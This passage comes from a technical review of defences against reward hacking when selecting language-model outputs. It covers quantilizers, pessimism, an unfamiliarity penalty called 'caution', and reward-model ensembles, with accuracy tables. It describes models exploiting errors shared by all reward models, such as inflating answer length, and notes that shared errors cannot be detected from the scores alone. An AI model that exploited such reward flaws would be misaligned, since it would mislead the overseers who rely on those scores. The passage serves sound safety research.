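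Under win rate, they measure the reward model's error by $\delta$, the rate at which it disagrees with the true ranking on pairs of ordinary answers. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n does as well as any selection method can in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. This differs from Huang and colleagues' result because missing rare answers with very high true rewards can greatly lower the average reward but hardly changes how often the selected answers win.

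Best-of-n can still be hacked under win rate, because part of the bound on its shortfall grows in proportion to $n\delta$. Sriraman and Block's variant is the quantilizer from earlier, with $q = 1/M$. It draws $N$ answers and returns a random one from the top $N/M$. Its error term grows with $M\delta$ instead, so drawing more samples at a fixed $M$ doesn't increase the risk of hacking.

Sriraman and Block also prove that chi-squared pessimism can do worse than this variant under win rate by an arbitrarily large factor. One relevant difference is that pessimism depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while the variant uses only their order. However, their paper contains no experiments, and $M$ needs tuning, as n does. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a developer doesn't need protection against large n.

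The choice between the two goals depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. A method that returns a slightly better answer 99% of the time and a dangerous one 1% of the time has a win rate of 99%, because win rate counts a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one as equal losses. That may be acceptable for a writing assistant but not for medical advice. On tasks where answers are either right or wrong, a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal according to both analyses.

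*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the degree of pessimism for each prompt according to how the proxy scores are spread near the maximum. If very high scores are rare, it selects almost as aggressively as best-of-n, and if they are common, it moves toward chi-squared pessimism. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed strategies across math, multiple-choice and preference tests with several combinations of models. But two prompts could have identical scores even though the top answers are excellent for one and wrong for the other, so the spread of the scores isn't enough to identify which high scores are mistaken.

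### Caution

Yu and colleagues consider chi-squared pessimism too conservative because it limits all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Their method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is and lowers its score accordingly.

It relies on a small predictor network that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations at one layer. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers that the frozen model gave to GSM8K training problems, with no labels for which answers were right. The predictor becomes accurate on typical answers and remains inaccurate on unusual ones, so its error can serve as a warning. With $T(y)$ for the real activations and $P(y)$ for the predicted ones, the corrected score is

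$$r(y) - \lambda\,\|P(y) - T(y)\|^2.$$

The penalty takes about as much compute as the reward. The predictor must not be too good, because one that also reproduces unusual activations can't be used to detect them. Larger predictors fit the activations more closely but led to slightly lower accuracy.

These are the accuracies with 512 samples per problem. The predictor had seen only GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test whether it transfers:

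| Selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model reached at most 79.3% accuracy at any n, and caution exceeded that. Yu and colleagues describe caution's accuracy as rising steadily with n, but their table shows a small decline from a peak of 82.6%. A version that predicted the output of a random network instead of learned activations recovered much less of the lost accuracy.

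On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, selecting the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model at all. This is strong evidence that the reward model was misleading there. It is weaker evidence that caution identifies correct reasoning, because many of the reward model's choices lacked the required final line, which typical answers usually include. In the laundry problem described earlier, the penalty for unfamiliarity moved the wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000, and Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the answer's format. The penalty would be less useful if the frozen model's typical answer were wrong, since it would then lower the ranking of the rare correct answers.

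Training the predictor does not require true rewards, but choosing a good value for $\lambda$, the penalty's weight from 0 to 1, may require them. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and between 79.8% and 81.0% with weights from 0.6 to 1, so a wide range of weights was safe. On BigBench-Hard, however, the best choice was to drop the reward model, and a developer could not have known that without the correct answers.

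### Ensembles of reward models

Another way to find suspicious scores is to score each answer with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With the minimum, an answer gets a falsely high score only if all five models overrate it.

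Experiments with reward model ensembles used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and a larger gold model as the true reward. They showed no overoptimization when the ensemble used its members' minimum reward or penalized their disagreement, even after a quarter of the training labels were flipped. Averaging the members' rewards did lead to overoptimization with the flipped labels. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels.

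An ensemble's protection against reward hacking depends on its reward models making different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained language models against ensembles and found that they could exploit errors common to every member. In one task, outputs doubled in length because all the reward models associated length with quality. That experiment changed the language models' weights, but an ensemble that gives long answers higher scores would also favor them when selecting outputs during decoding. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the members' errors are unbiased and independent, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members, but errors inherited from a common base model remain.

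The size of this effect is easy to calculate. For $J$ reward models whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the averaged error as

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance to 60% of $\sigma^2$, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%. In one audit, four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

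Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. The plain average picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the disagreement penalty for 13 each, and the best single model for 9. These differences are too small to show that any rule beats the average. The generator was very weak, with a correct answer among the candidates for only 41% of the problems. Coste and colleagues searched far more candidates and added label noise, so their conservative rules had more errors to prevent.

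Different kinds of metric may be a better source of variety than random seeds, because ranking translations by several metrics of different kinds improved on greedy decoding in the earlier experiments.

### When no trusted measure of quality exists

HedgeTune and SLOP need true rewards for calibration. Ensembles and caution don't, but they can't detect every shared mistake. Suppose five reward models each give an answer 8 points. Its true quality might be 8, or it might be 5, with all five models overrating it by 3. The scores, and any measure of disagreement computed from them, are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, detecting an error that all the models share requires outside evidence or further assumptions in addition to the scores.

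Caution uses extra information about the frozen model's typical answers, but it would miss a flaw common in those answers. The robot experiments show the same limit in practice. When the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the number of unsafe movements that the simulation had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 when the arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. Khattar and colleagues point out that no rule based only on the simulation's predictions could have filtered these out.

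Best-of-n, quantilizers and chi-squared pessimism limit how much selection can amplify the frozen model's harm, without anyone having to find the errors in the reward. A developer can choose the limit by deciding how much more harm than the frozen model's is tolerable. Adding caution or an ensemble to best-of-n doesn't weaken its limit. However, these limits don't imply that selected answers are better than unselected ones.

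To find out whether a larger search gives worse answers, a developer needs some judgment from outside the reward models, though perhaps not much. People could compare best-of-16 and best-of-64 answers to the same prompts without scoring them. Two hundred comparisons give a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which would be enough to notice if the best-of-64 answers lost 60% of the time, but not if they lost 52%.
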